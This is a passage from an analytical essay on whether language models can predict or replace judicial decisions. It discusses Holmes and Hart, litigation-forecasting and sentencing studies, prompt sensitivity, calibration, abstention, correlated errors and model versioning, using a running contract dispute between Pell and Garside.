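But the bad man is a client, and Holmes is describing law as his lawyer needs to see it. When Holmes turns to judges later in the same address, he complains that they have neglected their duty to weigh social advantage, rather than telling them to forecast. He calls it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that it dates from the time of Henry IV. The same objection applies to a system that repeats past rulings because they were the usual ones.

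The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the main objection in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A spectator can treat a rule as a statement that officials will probably punish whoever breaks it, but a judge uses the rule as her guide and the breach as her reason and justification for punishing. Hart accepts that the predictive aspect of the rule is "real enough", but considers it irrelevant to her purposes. Finnis, another legal philosopher, quotes Hart's remark that when a judge says a rule is valid, the statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

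Taken literally, the prophecy theory is circular for a judge. To find the law on Pell's bookcase, she would have to predict the court's decision, which is her own. She could forecast a win for either Pell or Garside and make the forecast true by ruling that way, so accuracy can't help her choose. She could forecast the appeal court's decision instead, but judges on the highest court would still face the same problem because there is no court above them to forecast.

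Hart thinks sayings like Holmes's exaggerate truths that other theorists have neglected. Holmes's saying is true for anyone deciding whether to sue, so a model that advises Pell can properly forecast what the court will do. The reasoning becomes circular only when somebody asks the model to rule, because it would then be predicting its own decision.

### Judges treated as weather

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) raise a similar objection to software in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*. They call the use of predictive systems in courts a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after B. F. Skinner's psychology, which studied how inputs produce outputs without examining the mind in between. They suggest that such a system treats a judge like a storm over Lake Ontario. Someone who doesn't understand the atmosphere but has data on 10,000 past storms may predict the next one's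 track better than a trained meteorologist who lacks the data. Unlike a storm, however, a judge can be persuaded and is expected to give reasons.

Defenders of opaque software sometimes answer that a judge's mind is a black box too. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that a judge has to explain an important decision, and that people can question and rebuke her if she discriminates.

Pasquale and Cashwell's main example is a 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues, who reported that their program predicted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%. The program counted sequences of one to four words, kept the 2,000 most frequent and ignored grammar. It worked from the court's own account of the facts, published with the ruling, so the text probably contained clues to the outcome. The program made mistakes when cases with opposite results used similar words, and Pasquale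 and Cashwell point out that its users might not easily have noticed these mistakes.

The technical part of this critique is out of date. Language models handle grammar, and some researchers now forecast from documents that existed before the ruling, as Pasquale and Cashwell demanded. The complaint about reasons still applies, because even if a model had clean data and high accuracy, researchers would have to show that what makes it accurate could also justify a ruling.

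### Forecasting American lawsuits from their filings

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* draws on 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. A language model extracted details from each document, such as the type of claim, the parties and any pending motions. A statistical model then estimated how likely the case was to end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. It made a new forecast at every filing, using only what was on the record by then.

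The outcome to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for 61% of documents, while always answering "settlement" would have been correct for 45%. Forecasts that gave a win more than 90% probability were correct for 97% of documents, and equally confident forecasts of a loss were correct for 95%. The model made such forecasts for about one document in twenty.

The five most informative features all recorded how often plaintiffs had won the earlier cases whose documents most resembled those in the current case. The researchers compare this to a lawyer's reasoning by analogy, but a lawyer who cites an earlier case must say which shared fact matters in law, and her opponent can answer that another fact makes the cases different. The software turns each document into 384 numbers, finds the earlier documents with the closest numbers and counts how many of those cases the plaintiffs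 won. The documents might be similar because the cases share a legally decisive fact, or because a type of company words its claims in a certain way.

About a third of the outcomes the model had to forecast were settlements, which are chosen by the parties rather than the court. The outcomes counted as losses included dismissals on procedural grounds and any settlements that the court's register recorded only as dismissals. The researchers also suspect that many of the clearest cases were clear because nobody really contested them. State courts hear large numbers of routine claims by companies against people without lawyers, and a defendant who expects to lose may not respond at all. A forecast that such a defendant will lose can be 97% reliable without showing that she owes the money. If a court turned that forecast into a ruling, it would be ruling against her because other defendants had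 not responded.

The researchers measured how uncertain each forecast was by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each of the three outcomes. The entropy *H* is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. They then divided the documents into fifteen groups, from lowest to highest entropy. In each group, they compared the full model with a simpler one that knew only basic facts, such as the area of law and the stage of the case. When the two models disagreed in the lowest-entropy group, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the highest-entropy group, the simpler model was right slightly more often. Among cases of similar length, the average forecast was no more certain late in the case, after new filings, than at the start.

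The researchers can't tell whether the law left the uncertain cases open or the decisive information never reached the record. This hardly matters for a forecaster, which can give Pell a 40% chance of winning, a 35% chance of losing and a 25% chance of settling, and has done its job well if those odds are accurate. A judge has to decide the case, so announcing the same odds at the end of the hearing would not be enough. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* recommends confident forecasts for purposes such as valuing settlements and setting insurers' reserves, but cautions against treating prediction as a substitute for legal reasoning.

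### Learning one judge's habits

In the American study, information about judges and law firms added little once the model had the record and the comparable cases. *The Judge Variable* finds that the individual judge matters much more. It covers 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that a judge may consider but doesn't rank them, so judges have plenty of discretion. The best of the paper's thirteen specialist models, each trained on a single judge's rulings, reached an F1 of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had twenty to a hundred times as much training data.

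The study concludes that specialists consistently do better, but its detailed results are mixed. With one standard method, four of the thirteen specialists scored below the general model in the first run and two in the second. One judge's model rose from worst of all in the first run, at 76%, to third best in the second, at 86%, after a change in how the training data balanced the three possible outcomes. The specialists' test sets contained only 62 to 165 rulings, many of them about siblings in the same case. Each model was also tested on its own judges' cases, so a high score could mean that those cases were easier to predict. The inputs included whether each parent was fit to look after the child, which a language model had extracted from the judgment itself, so outcome leakage may have helped every model.

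The study gives better evidence for a judge effect when it reports that what a specialist learned about one judge did not transfer to others. That is believable for child custody, where the law leaves much undecided, and it doesn't contradict the American result. The American cases covered seven areas of law, and the outcomes of similar cases may already have reflected a judge's influence.

If judges do differ this much, modelling each one separately is a good way to forecast their rulings, but it would be a strange way to decide cases. A model of a judge who rarely orders shared custody will forecast her rulings better if it learns that habit, but it would also reproduce the habit whether or not it was lawful. Someone would also have to choose which judge's model to use for each family's case. France makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional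 behaviour, with up to five years in prison, so *The Judge Variable* had to replace every name with a pseudonym.

### Good reasons and correct forecasts

Language models can write out reasons for a forecast, so researchers can check whether better reasoning goes with more accurate forecasts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested this on freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 received the facts and the national law, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court would find a violation. One prompt gave no method, another gave an expert's version of the four steps, and a third used a method the model had worked out from the court's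 official guide.

Three senior law students rated each step from 1 to 5 for how fully it dealt with the issue, compared with the court's own reasoning. The expert's steps raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve the forecasts. Forecasts were right in 77% of cases with the expert's steps and 82% with no method, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 77%. Across 60 rated answers, ratings were almost uncorrelated with whether the forecast was correct (correlation 0.08). Answers with correct forecasts averaged 4.27, and those with incorrect forecasts averaged 4.20.

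The sample is too small to show that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated. The 60 answers came from only 22 cases, and the accuracy figures imply that the wrong forecasts concerned about five of those cases. Even if all 60 answers were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.3, and the repeated cases widen that range. Any real relationship is also harder to detect because most ratings were 4 or 5 and the students' exact scores agreed little more than expected by chance. Because the students compared each answer with the court's reasoning, a good argument for the opposite result might have lost marks.

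The study shows that a model can achieve respectable accuracy while reasoning poorly. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have settled the case, but the model went on to the remaining steps as if the point were still open. It relied heavily on a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court had overturned. It also missed the practical point that persuaded the judges in Strasbourg, which was that prison staff couldn't reasonably check masses of photocopies for hidden messages. The model's input partly explains these failures, because it omitted the parties' agreement that the interference had a legal basis. But a prisoner who received the model's assessment as a judgment would not know whether the state had broken the law or why.

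### When a forecast is evidence of the law

A more careful defence of prediction is that a sound court usually gets the law right, so an accurate forecast of its ruling is evidence of what the law requires. This defence doesn't depend on law being whatever courts do. When US federal judges have to apply a state's law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't decided, they reason in a similar way and ask how that court would rule. Hart's objection has less force here because the judge is forecasting another court's ruling, not her own.

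Whether the defence works depends on what makes the forecast accurate. In the Hale and Marsh example, suppose the judges' rulings are correct 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. The forecaster matches 80% of the rulings. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would be right about the law in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the claims, but it is right in only 50%. All its accuracy comes from the judge's name, which is unrelated to the merits, so correct rulings don't make the forecasts correct about the law. The federal judge's forecast is better evidence of what the law requires because she bases it on the state's statutes and earlier rulings, which the state's own judges would have to use.

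Suppose a model gives Garside an 85% chance of winning because buyers with nothing in writing usually lose. If courts heard those buyers and found that they couldn't prove what they told the seller, the forecast reflects a legally relevant matter, which is who has to prove the telephone call. It is then fair evidence that Pell's claim is weak, though the judge must still decide whether to believe her. If the buyers lost because they missed their hearings, the forecast is still 85%, but it isn't evidence about the claim of Pell, who has come to her hearing with photographs. The forecast would also mislead if Parliament had changed the rule since those buyers lost.

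Researchers can test a forecaster for this by changing details that should make no legal difference, such as the judge's name or whether the claimant has a lawyer, and checking whether the forecast changes. They can then add a decisive fact, such as an email in which Garside acknowledges the records, and check whether the forecast changes enough. Passing both tests would make a model's forecasts much better evidence of what the law requires than its match rate alone does. Pell would still be entitled to reasons. A solicitor could sensibly advise her that "a good court would probably rule against you", but a judgment that said only that would give her nothing to appeal against.

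### When the forecaster replaces the court

A forecast of what a sound court would decide is evidence of what the law requires only while the court is still deciding cases. Suppose judges have been granting 60% of a certain type of claim. A model that maximizes its accuracy by forecasting "granted" every time will be right 60% of the time. If the court then lets the model decide these claims, the model will grant all of them. The next version, trained on a record in which every recent claim succeeded, will forecast "granted" with complete confidence and match that record perfectly. Measured accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, although nobody has learned anything about the law, and the judges' reasons for refusing 40% of the claims have disappeared from the data. The model could instead keep the old proportions by choosing its rulings at random, but then chance would decide each claim.

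Keeping some human decisions slows this down without stopping it. If judges still decide a share *h* of the claims and the model grants all the rest, the share of successful claims in the new record is:

0.6*h* + (1 − *h*)

When judges decide one claim in ten, that comes to 96%. Anyone who trains a model on the whole record will still conclude that such claims nearly always succeed.

Human courts also follow their own earlier rulings, and precedent can entrench a mistake for decades. But a judge who follows a precedent has to explain why it applies, the losing party can argue that it doesn't, and a higher court can overrule it. Those arguments add new reasons to the record, but a model that learns only how often each side won doesn't use them.

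The people who bring cases will change their behavior too. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass assumes for the sake of argument that software could reproduce a court's rulings perfectly, and shows that replacing the court could still change the results. A judge might, for example, always side with whichever party hires a certain expert witness. This affects few cases while nobody knows about it, but if a faithful copy of the judge makes the pattern visible, everyone will try to hire that expert. Blass also gives a real example from American medical negligence law, where legislators capped damages for pain and suffering and lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses, which the caps didn't cover. Awards for those losses rose sharply and offset part of what the caps saved.

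Garside's trade could adapt just as easily. If joiners learned that the system nearly always rejects claims based on a telephone call, some would discuss customers' plans only by telephone. Past buyers with nothing in writing included forgetful, mistaken and honest people, but future ones would also include many whom sellers had deliberately steered away from email. The model would keep applying the pattern it learned from past buyers, and its own rulings would seem to confirm that pattern.

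Prediction can influence the law even if judges still make every decision. Pasquale and Cashwell warn that predictive systems would become "an engine of influence", because lawyers may use them to decide which cases to pursue, and overloaded courts may use them to decide which to hear first. If solicitors turn away clients who a model predicts will lose, arguments that might have changed the law never reach a judge, and they are also missing from the record used for later predictions.

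A court that let a model decide disputes between buyers and sellers could protect itself by sending a random sample to judges who don't see the model's answer, and by training and testing later versions only on those judges' rulings. The sample would show when sellers had changed their behaviour, and would give new arguments a chance to succeed. The court would have to keep sampling for as long as it used the model, so it would still need judges who regularly hear these disputes.

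## Average agreement with judges and reliability in a single case

A model that matched the court in 180 of 200 closed claims has a good average, but that average may not apply to Ruth Pell's claim. Suppose that 160 of the claims depended on documents, and the model matched the court in 156 of them. The other 40, like Pell's, depended on what somebody had said, and it matched the court in 24. The overall rate is 90%, but the rate for claims like Pell's is 60%, and with only 40 of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A researcher could narrow the group further, to disputed conversations with a text message that partly supports one side, but might then have only three claims left. Any figure for the reliability of a single ruling comes from a group of cases that somebody has to choose.

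### Two offenders and 123 retired judges

Criminal sentences are useful for studying this problem because they are numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart two decisions are. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and colleagues compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. They gave the models three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt states the task without examples, a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.

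The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they measured accuracy against the judges' average, which they call a conservative benchmark. All the models deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers reason that models that outperform the judges on even this minimal standard are closer to "any plausible ground truth", and conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

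The condition about proper prompting matters in practice because a court would have to choose its prompt without knowing what 123 judges would have done with the case. Worked examples can also give a model the usual sentence for an offence, and it may then come close to the judges' average without taking anything about the offender into account.

### What closeness to the average judge proves

For one kind of model the argument is sound. Let *X* be the sentence of a judge drawn at random, *m* the average of all the judges' sentences and *t* the correct sentence. Then, whatever *t* is:

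|*m* − *t*| ≤ E|*X* − *t*|

The left side is the error of a model that gives exactly the judges' average, and the right side is the judges' average error. The inequality holds because errors from harsh and lenient judges partly cancel in *m*, but not when the sizes of those errors are averaged. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 11 years, an average of 7. If the correct sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 2 years, while the judges are wrong by 1, 1 and 6, or about 2.7 on average. If the correct sentence is 12 years, all three judges are too lenient, so nothing cancels and both figures are 5.

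So a model that gives the judges' average sentence is at least as accurate as the judges are on average, and we can establish this without knowing the correct sentence. But the model can still be less accurate than most of the judges. When the correct sentence was 5 years, two of the three judges came closer than the model, and the judge who gave 11 years accounted for most of the judges' average error.

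The trouble starts when a model is merely closer to the average than the judges typically are, which is all that the comparison in the study requires. Suppose the judges' sentences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years. Their average distance from the mean is then 3 × √(2/π), or about 2.4 years. A model that always gives 2 years more than the mean passes the test, but whether it is more accurate depends on where the correct sentence lies:

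| Correct sentence | Model's error | Judges' average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years above the judges' mean | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| At the judges' mean | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 years below the judges' mean | 5 years | 3.5 years |

In this example, the model does worse than the average judge once the judges as a group are more than about five months too severe. If errors are squared, so that a six-year mistake counts four times as much as a three-year one, the threshold rises to fifteen months, because squaring gives more weight to the judges at the extremes. The model's error can exceed the judges' average error by no more than its distance from their mean, which is two years here. But the claim about "any plausible ground truth" fails for such a model, and readers need to know how far each model was from the judges' mean, and in which direction, to judge how badly the claim might fail.

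Judges as a group can plausibly be too severe or too lenient. Legislators who raise the minimum sentence for rape often do so because they think judges have been too lenient, while campaigners against long prison terms think judges have been too severe. Both complaints are about the average sentence judges give, so neither side would accept that average as correct.

One can reply that courts need an improvement on present practice, and that waiting for agreement on the ideal sentence means never improving anything. Chiao makes a version of this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a book edited by Ryberg and Roberts, responds that incremental improvement can be worthwhile, but that one has to know which ideal a change is aiming at before calling it an improvement. This claim is slightly too strong, because the inequality shows that a model exactly at the mean is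 no worse than the average judge under any ideal, but it is right for every other model.

### Telling cases apart

A rule that assigned one fixed sentence to every rape case and another to every violence case could do as well as the models in this comparison. If the two sentences were close to the judges' averages, the rule would deviate less than the judges did. But it would give the same sentence to a man who broke a stranger's jaw with a bottle and to one who pushed his brother down two steps.

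The card's weakness would appear only with more cases of each offence. Suppose appropriate sentences for violence average 4 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and individual judges' sentences scatter around the appropriate one with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Always answering "4 years" would then be wrong by 1.6 years on average, compared with 1.2 for the judges. But in a typical case, for which 4 years is right, the card makes no error and is more accurate than nearly every judge. An experiment with one case of each offence can't distinguish the card from a careful sentencer.

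*Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study that used a varied set of real cases, found a strong correlation between models' predictions and the sentences courts had passed, as well as consistency between runs and between models. A model that always gave the same sentence would show no such correlation, so this is better evidence that models respond to differences between cases. But correlation doesn't measure whether predicted sentences are too long or too short overall. Adding two years to every prediction, or doubling every prediction, leaves it unchanged. It also tends to be high when the cases range from minor to very serious, even if a model can't rank two similar assaults.

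The earlier study *AI in terrorism sentencing* covered a narrower group of cases, terrorism-related attempted murders in Israeli civilian and military courts. The models' predictions closely matched the judges' sentences, but the models had significant trouble with the particulars of individual cases. One would expect that pattern from a system that has learned the usual sentence for an offence better than the reasons for departing from it.

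A more direct test would use pairs of cases that differ in one legally relevant fact, such as a guilty plea or a weapon, and check whether the model's sentence changes in the right direction and by a defensible amount. The test would need dozens of pairs because a model may handle guilty pleas well and provocation badly.

### Repeated runs and new cases

Researchers can run a model again at almost no cost, so reports often contain large numbers of decisions on very few cases. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, for instance, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with a sympathetic defendant. Suppose that upholding was correct, so that the model made no errors. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this record solves:

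(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05

If a model makes no errors in 25 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 11%, because a model with that error rate would still get through all 25 without a mistake about one time in twenty. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the researchers would need 299 trials without an error.

The 11% bound applies only to that appeal. The experiment contains one legal problem, so it provides only one independent trial for estimating the error rate on other appeals. With one trial and no errors, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

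The difference between runs and cases shows up in the uncertainty of an average score. If a researcher tests *K* cases and runs each one *R* times, the variance of the average is:

*B*/*K* + *W*/(*KR*)

Here *B* is the variance between cases and *W* is the variance between runs of the same case. Extra runs shrink only the term that contains *R*, so running one case a million times leaves *B* at full size. Running 25 cases once each therefore provides much more information about a twenty-sixth case than running one case 25 times, although both would appear in a table as 25 decisions.

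Running a model repeatedly on the same cases does show whether its errors are random or consistent. Two models could each be right 90% of the time but err differently. One errs at random, with a 10% chance of a wrong ruling each time it runs on any case. The other gives the same ruling every time it runs on a case, and is wrong in a tenth of cases. If a court ran each model five times per case and took the majority ruling, the first model's error rate would fall to about 1%, while the second's would stay at 10%.

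### The same question in other words

The phrasing of the question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each of which depended on how ordinary people would understand a word. In one, a car accident damages a satellite navigation unit, and the policy covers "accessories". The researchers used nine phrasings to ask whether the policyholder was covered. They reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", offered lettered options in either order, and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was, or was not, covered.

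In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine wordings. For one model, changing the question from whether it agreed that the person was covered to whether it agreed that he was not covered shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 46 percentage points, even in the version trained to follow instructions.

Some of the nine questions are awkward for people too, such as whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered. Part of the inconsistency therefore reflects trouble with negatives rather than doubt about the policy. But when the researchers dropped the four wordings that most often produced a minority answer, the models were unanimous in only about a third of cases. The researchers also used no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and they took each model's judgment from the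 probabilities of its first word. They say their results may understate what models can do.

The same study compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4, asked the plain yes-or-no question, did best, matching the human majority in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. The 83% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the probability cutoff between "no" and "yes".

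A later test suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as graders of other systems' answers, on 880 items in four tasks. It compared how often each model agreed with itself when the wording changed with how often it did so when nothing changed. If a model gives the same verdict on 90% of exact repeats and 80% of rewordings, the new wording accounts for only ten of the twenty points of disagreement. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Agreement fell most, by 0.181, on the task where models had to place answers on an ordered scale; the next largest drop was 0.057. Grading isn't adjudication, but a prison term is also a point on a scale, so sentencing may be more sensitive to wording than a choice between two parties.

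*Prompting from the bench* warns of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until the model gives the answer it wants. Tom Garside could do this before the hearing and attach the best result to his defence. A court can prevent this on its own system by fixing one prompt for everyone. Pell and Garside would then get equal treatment, but the outcome might still depend on an official's choice of words, and no litigant would see the answers that other wordings would have produced. It would be safer to put each claim to the model in several wordings and send the claim to a judge if the answers differ.

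### Confidence and abstention

Sending a doubtful claim to a judge is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer when an answer is likely to be wrong. To abstain well, a system needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the rulings it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Calibration alone would not help Pell. A model that assigned 90% confidence to its answer on each of the 200 claims would be perfectly calibrated, since it was right in 180 (taking the court's rulings as correct). But it would give her the same figure as a claimant with a signed order form, even though it was right in 60% of claims like hers. To help her, the model's confidence would also have to be lower in the cases it gets wrong.

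*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models often overstate their confidence when they express it in words or numbers. It also cites evidence that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the type of question changes. Both problems matter for law. In Demir's pilot for the test with missing holdings, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence in its wrong choices averaged 0.91.

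One remedy is to test which values of a model's uncertainty score can be trusted, whatever the score nominally means. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure for this. The user sets a maximum error rate, say 5%, and runs the model on a calibration set of cases with known answers. For each possible cut-off on the uncertainty score, the procedure counts the errors among the cases the model would have answered and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It then picks the cut-off that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping the bound below 5%. By the arithmetic used above for repeated runs, a court would need at least 59 answered cases with no errors to support that limit with 95% confidence.

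It also matters which error rate the limit applies to. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes the chance that a system releases a wrong answer from the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose a system receives 1,000 claims, rules on 100 and gets 40 of those wrong. A ministry could truthfully advertise that the system wrongly decided only 4% of all claims, even though 40% of the people who received a ruling received a wrong one.

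Any such limit holds only if new claims resemble those in the calibration set, and it is measured against the courts' answers, including any mistaken ones. If joiners have since moved all their conversations to the telephone, for example, the cut-off no longer guarantees anything.

Abstaining also has a cost, which Demir measured. Besides ordinary language models, the experiment included "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right one, compared with 38% for the best ordinary model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also declined to answer in 26% of the items that did have a correct holding, while every ordinary model did so in fewer than 8%. Demir scores a system by:

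cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

The weight *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Demir knows of no empirical estimate for legal research and tries values of 1, 5 and 10. *k* should presumably be much higher for a system that issues final rulings than for one that suggests cases to a clerk who will look them up. Somebody has to set it, and a ministry with a backlog will be tempted to set it low because that means fewer reviews.

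A citation checker can stop after answering "none of these", but when a model abstains on Pell's claim, a judge still has to decide it.

### The noise litigants already face

Defenders of automated sentencing can fairly say that nobody applies these tests to judges. A defendant never learns how another judge would have sentenced him, or how confident his own judge was. The little evidence about how judges would do on such tests is troubling.

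Uhl and Pickett (2025) found a way to observe many people sentencing the same offender with something at stake. In Poland's judicial examination, several hundred candidates spend six hours on a detailed case file, and their careers depend on the result. Cambridge's Institute of Criminology reports how they would have punished one offender:

| Type of sentence | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 54% |
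| Community service | 30% |
| Immediate prison term | 9% |
| Fine | 5% |

Two candidates drawn at random would choose the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time (the sum of the squares of these shares). Candidates who chose the same type often differed on the amount, and prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. Uhl and Pickett describe criminal sentencing as "closer to roulette than to justice". For the same theft, some candidates would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine equal to the price of six Big Macs, and others would have sent the thief to prison for four months.

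The people in this study were examination candidates, and experience on the bench may narrow such differences. But Uhl used the examination because he considers answers in experiments with fictional cases "cheap talk", since a busy judge may skim a short description and name a figure that will affect nobody. This criticism also applies to the experiment with the 123 retired judges, who sentenced fictional offenders. If some of them paid little attention, their sentences would have varied more than in a real court, and the models' advantage in consistency would be smaller than it looked.

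Still, much of the spread between judges is probably real, and a model that reduced it would do some good. A person who goes to prison when nine in ten sentencers would have spared him has suffered an injustice, and a light sentence for someone else doesn't help him. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related argument from supporters of models in legal interpretation, who expect models to limit judges' discretion and stop "dictionary shopping", which means consulting dictionaries until one gives the desired definition. But the paper also notes that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it.

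Consistency can also make the overall result worse. Suppose the judges' average sentence is correct and the model always adds two years to the correct sentence. The model's error is 2 years in each case, compared with an average of 2.4 years for the judges. But across 100 offenders, the judges' errors roughly cancel out, while the model's add up to 200 extra years of imprisonment.

The best argument for consistency is that a constant error is easier to correct than a variable one. If a panel of judges sentenced a sample of cases and the model's sentences were always two years longer than the panel's mean, the court could subtract two years. The corrected sentences would match the judges' average, and the inequality above would guarantee that they were no less accurate than the average judge's. This would work only if the gap was constant. If the model's sentences were four years too long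 for young offenders and right for older ones, subtracting the average gap would leave them too long for young offenders and make them too short for older ones.

Courts can also reduce noise without a model. If three judges sentence independently and the court averages their sentences, a standard deviation of 3 years falls to about 1.7, but this takes three times as much of judges' time. Uhl suggests a much less time-consuming approach, which is to collect data on how judges see themselves and each other so that they become aware of the differences. He points out that a judge can be the harshest in her district without knowing it.

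### The same mistake in every court

Replacing many judges with one model changes how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose 1,000 claims a year raise the same point, such as whether a customer's remark on the telephone makes her purpose known to the seller. If judges err independently in 10% of them, they will decide about 100 claims wrongly, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If every court instead uses one model that has a 10% chance of getting the point wrong, the expected number of errors is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

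Buying models from several companies may not restore the variety. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 150 cases, compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, and their recommendations were consistently biased towards rehabilitation. If parole boards everywhere adopted these systems, release policy would change without anybody voting for it, though many people would welcome a bias towards rehabilitation and the human decisions may have been too strict.

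Demir gives an example of a shared mistake. In one item, a court explains that it can't introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and the correct holding is missing from the list. All six ordinary language models, from five companies, chose the same wrong holding, about claims and remedies that somebody had failed to pursue in time. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these". Demir picked this single item as an illustration, and the wider results are more encouraging. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations, so the two do not always fail together. Different versions of one company's model probably offer less protection, and *JudgeSense* does not count closely related versions as separate evidence.

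One advantage of a shared mistake is that a court can fix it once. If the model always gets the telephone point wrong, a single reviewed claim may expose the problem, and the correction then reaches every court at the same time, faster than anyone could correct hundreds of judges. But somebody has to review the right claim first. With one model, every court in the country would rule the same way, so Pell and another buyer could both lose for the same reason without any conflicting ruling to alert their lawyers to the point.

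## Model versions and whether findings can be reproduced

A score on 200 closed claims applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions. The company may have replaced both by the time a court starts using the system, without changing the product's name. If every court uses the same model, an update can also change decisions in all of them on the same day.

### What can change under one name

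A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how probable each next piece of text is. Companies often give each set of weights a dated name, such as GPT-4o-2024-05-13. Other versions of GPT-4o were released in August and November 2024, so a study that reports only "GPT-4o" could have used any of the three. Safety training, the part of training that teaches a model what to refuse or advise against, also alters the weights. It can change a model's advice about a contract without changing its knowledge of contract law.

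Companies can also change a chat product without changing the model's weights. They usually place hidden instructions ahead of the user's question, and they decide which search tools the model can use. These tools can greatly affect how well it performs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them. It found 58.2% of the errors from the text alone and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web.

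Default settings vary too. According to Debevoise, the name "GPT-5" covered several modes in ChatGPT. The "Thinking" mode typically took 30 to 90 seconds and accepted about 294 pages, while "Pro" took three to ten minutes. Companies can also remove settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any request for a non-default temperature, so nobody can rerun an old temperature-0 experiment on them.

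How much of this a researcher can control depends on whether she uses a closed service, where the model stays on the company's computers, or downloads the weights:

| What can change | Closed service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and safety training | She can choose a dated release until the company retires it | She can keep the file for good |
| Hidden instructions | She can write her own through the programming interface, but can't see those in the chat product | She writes all of them |
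| Search tools | She can switch them off or save what they return | She can search a saved collection |
| Settings | She can record the ones the company offers | She can record all of them |
| Hardware and numerical precision | The company seldom discloses them | She can record them |

Liu and colleagues list the size, processors and numerical precision of the models they downloaded and ran on their own machines, but leave those entries blank for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Records for downloaded models can still be unclear. They call one model Qwen3.6-27B in their results but Qwen3.5-27B in their list of specifications. The downloaded models also did worse, and the best of them found 65% of the planted errors with the same search tools. A court that wants a model it can keep may therefore have to accept a weaker one.

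### Different models, opposite advice

Suppose a hotel offers Tom Garside far more than £1,400 for the week he has promised to Ruth Pell. If he breaks their contract, he owes her expectation damages, enough money to put her where she would have been had he built the bookcase. If he would still be better off after paying her, economists call the breach efficient. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether breaking such a promise is wrong.

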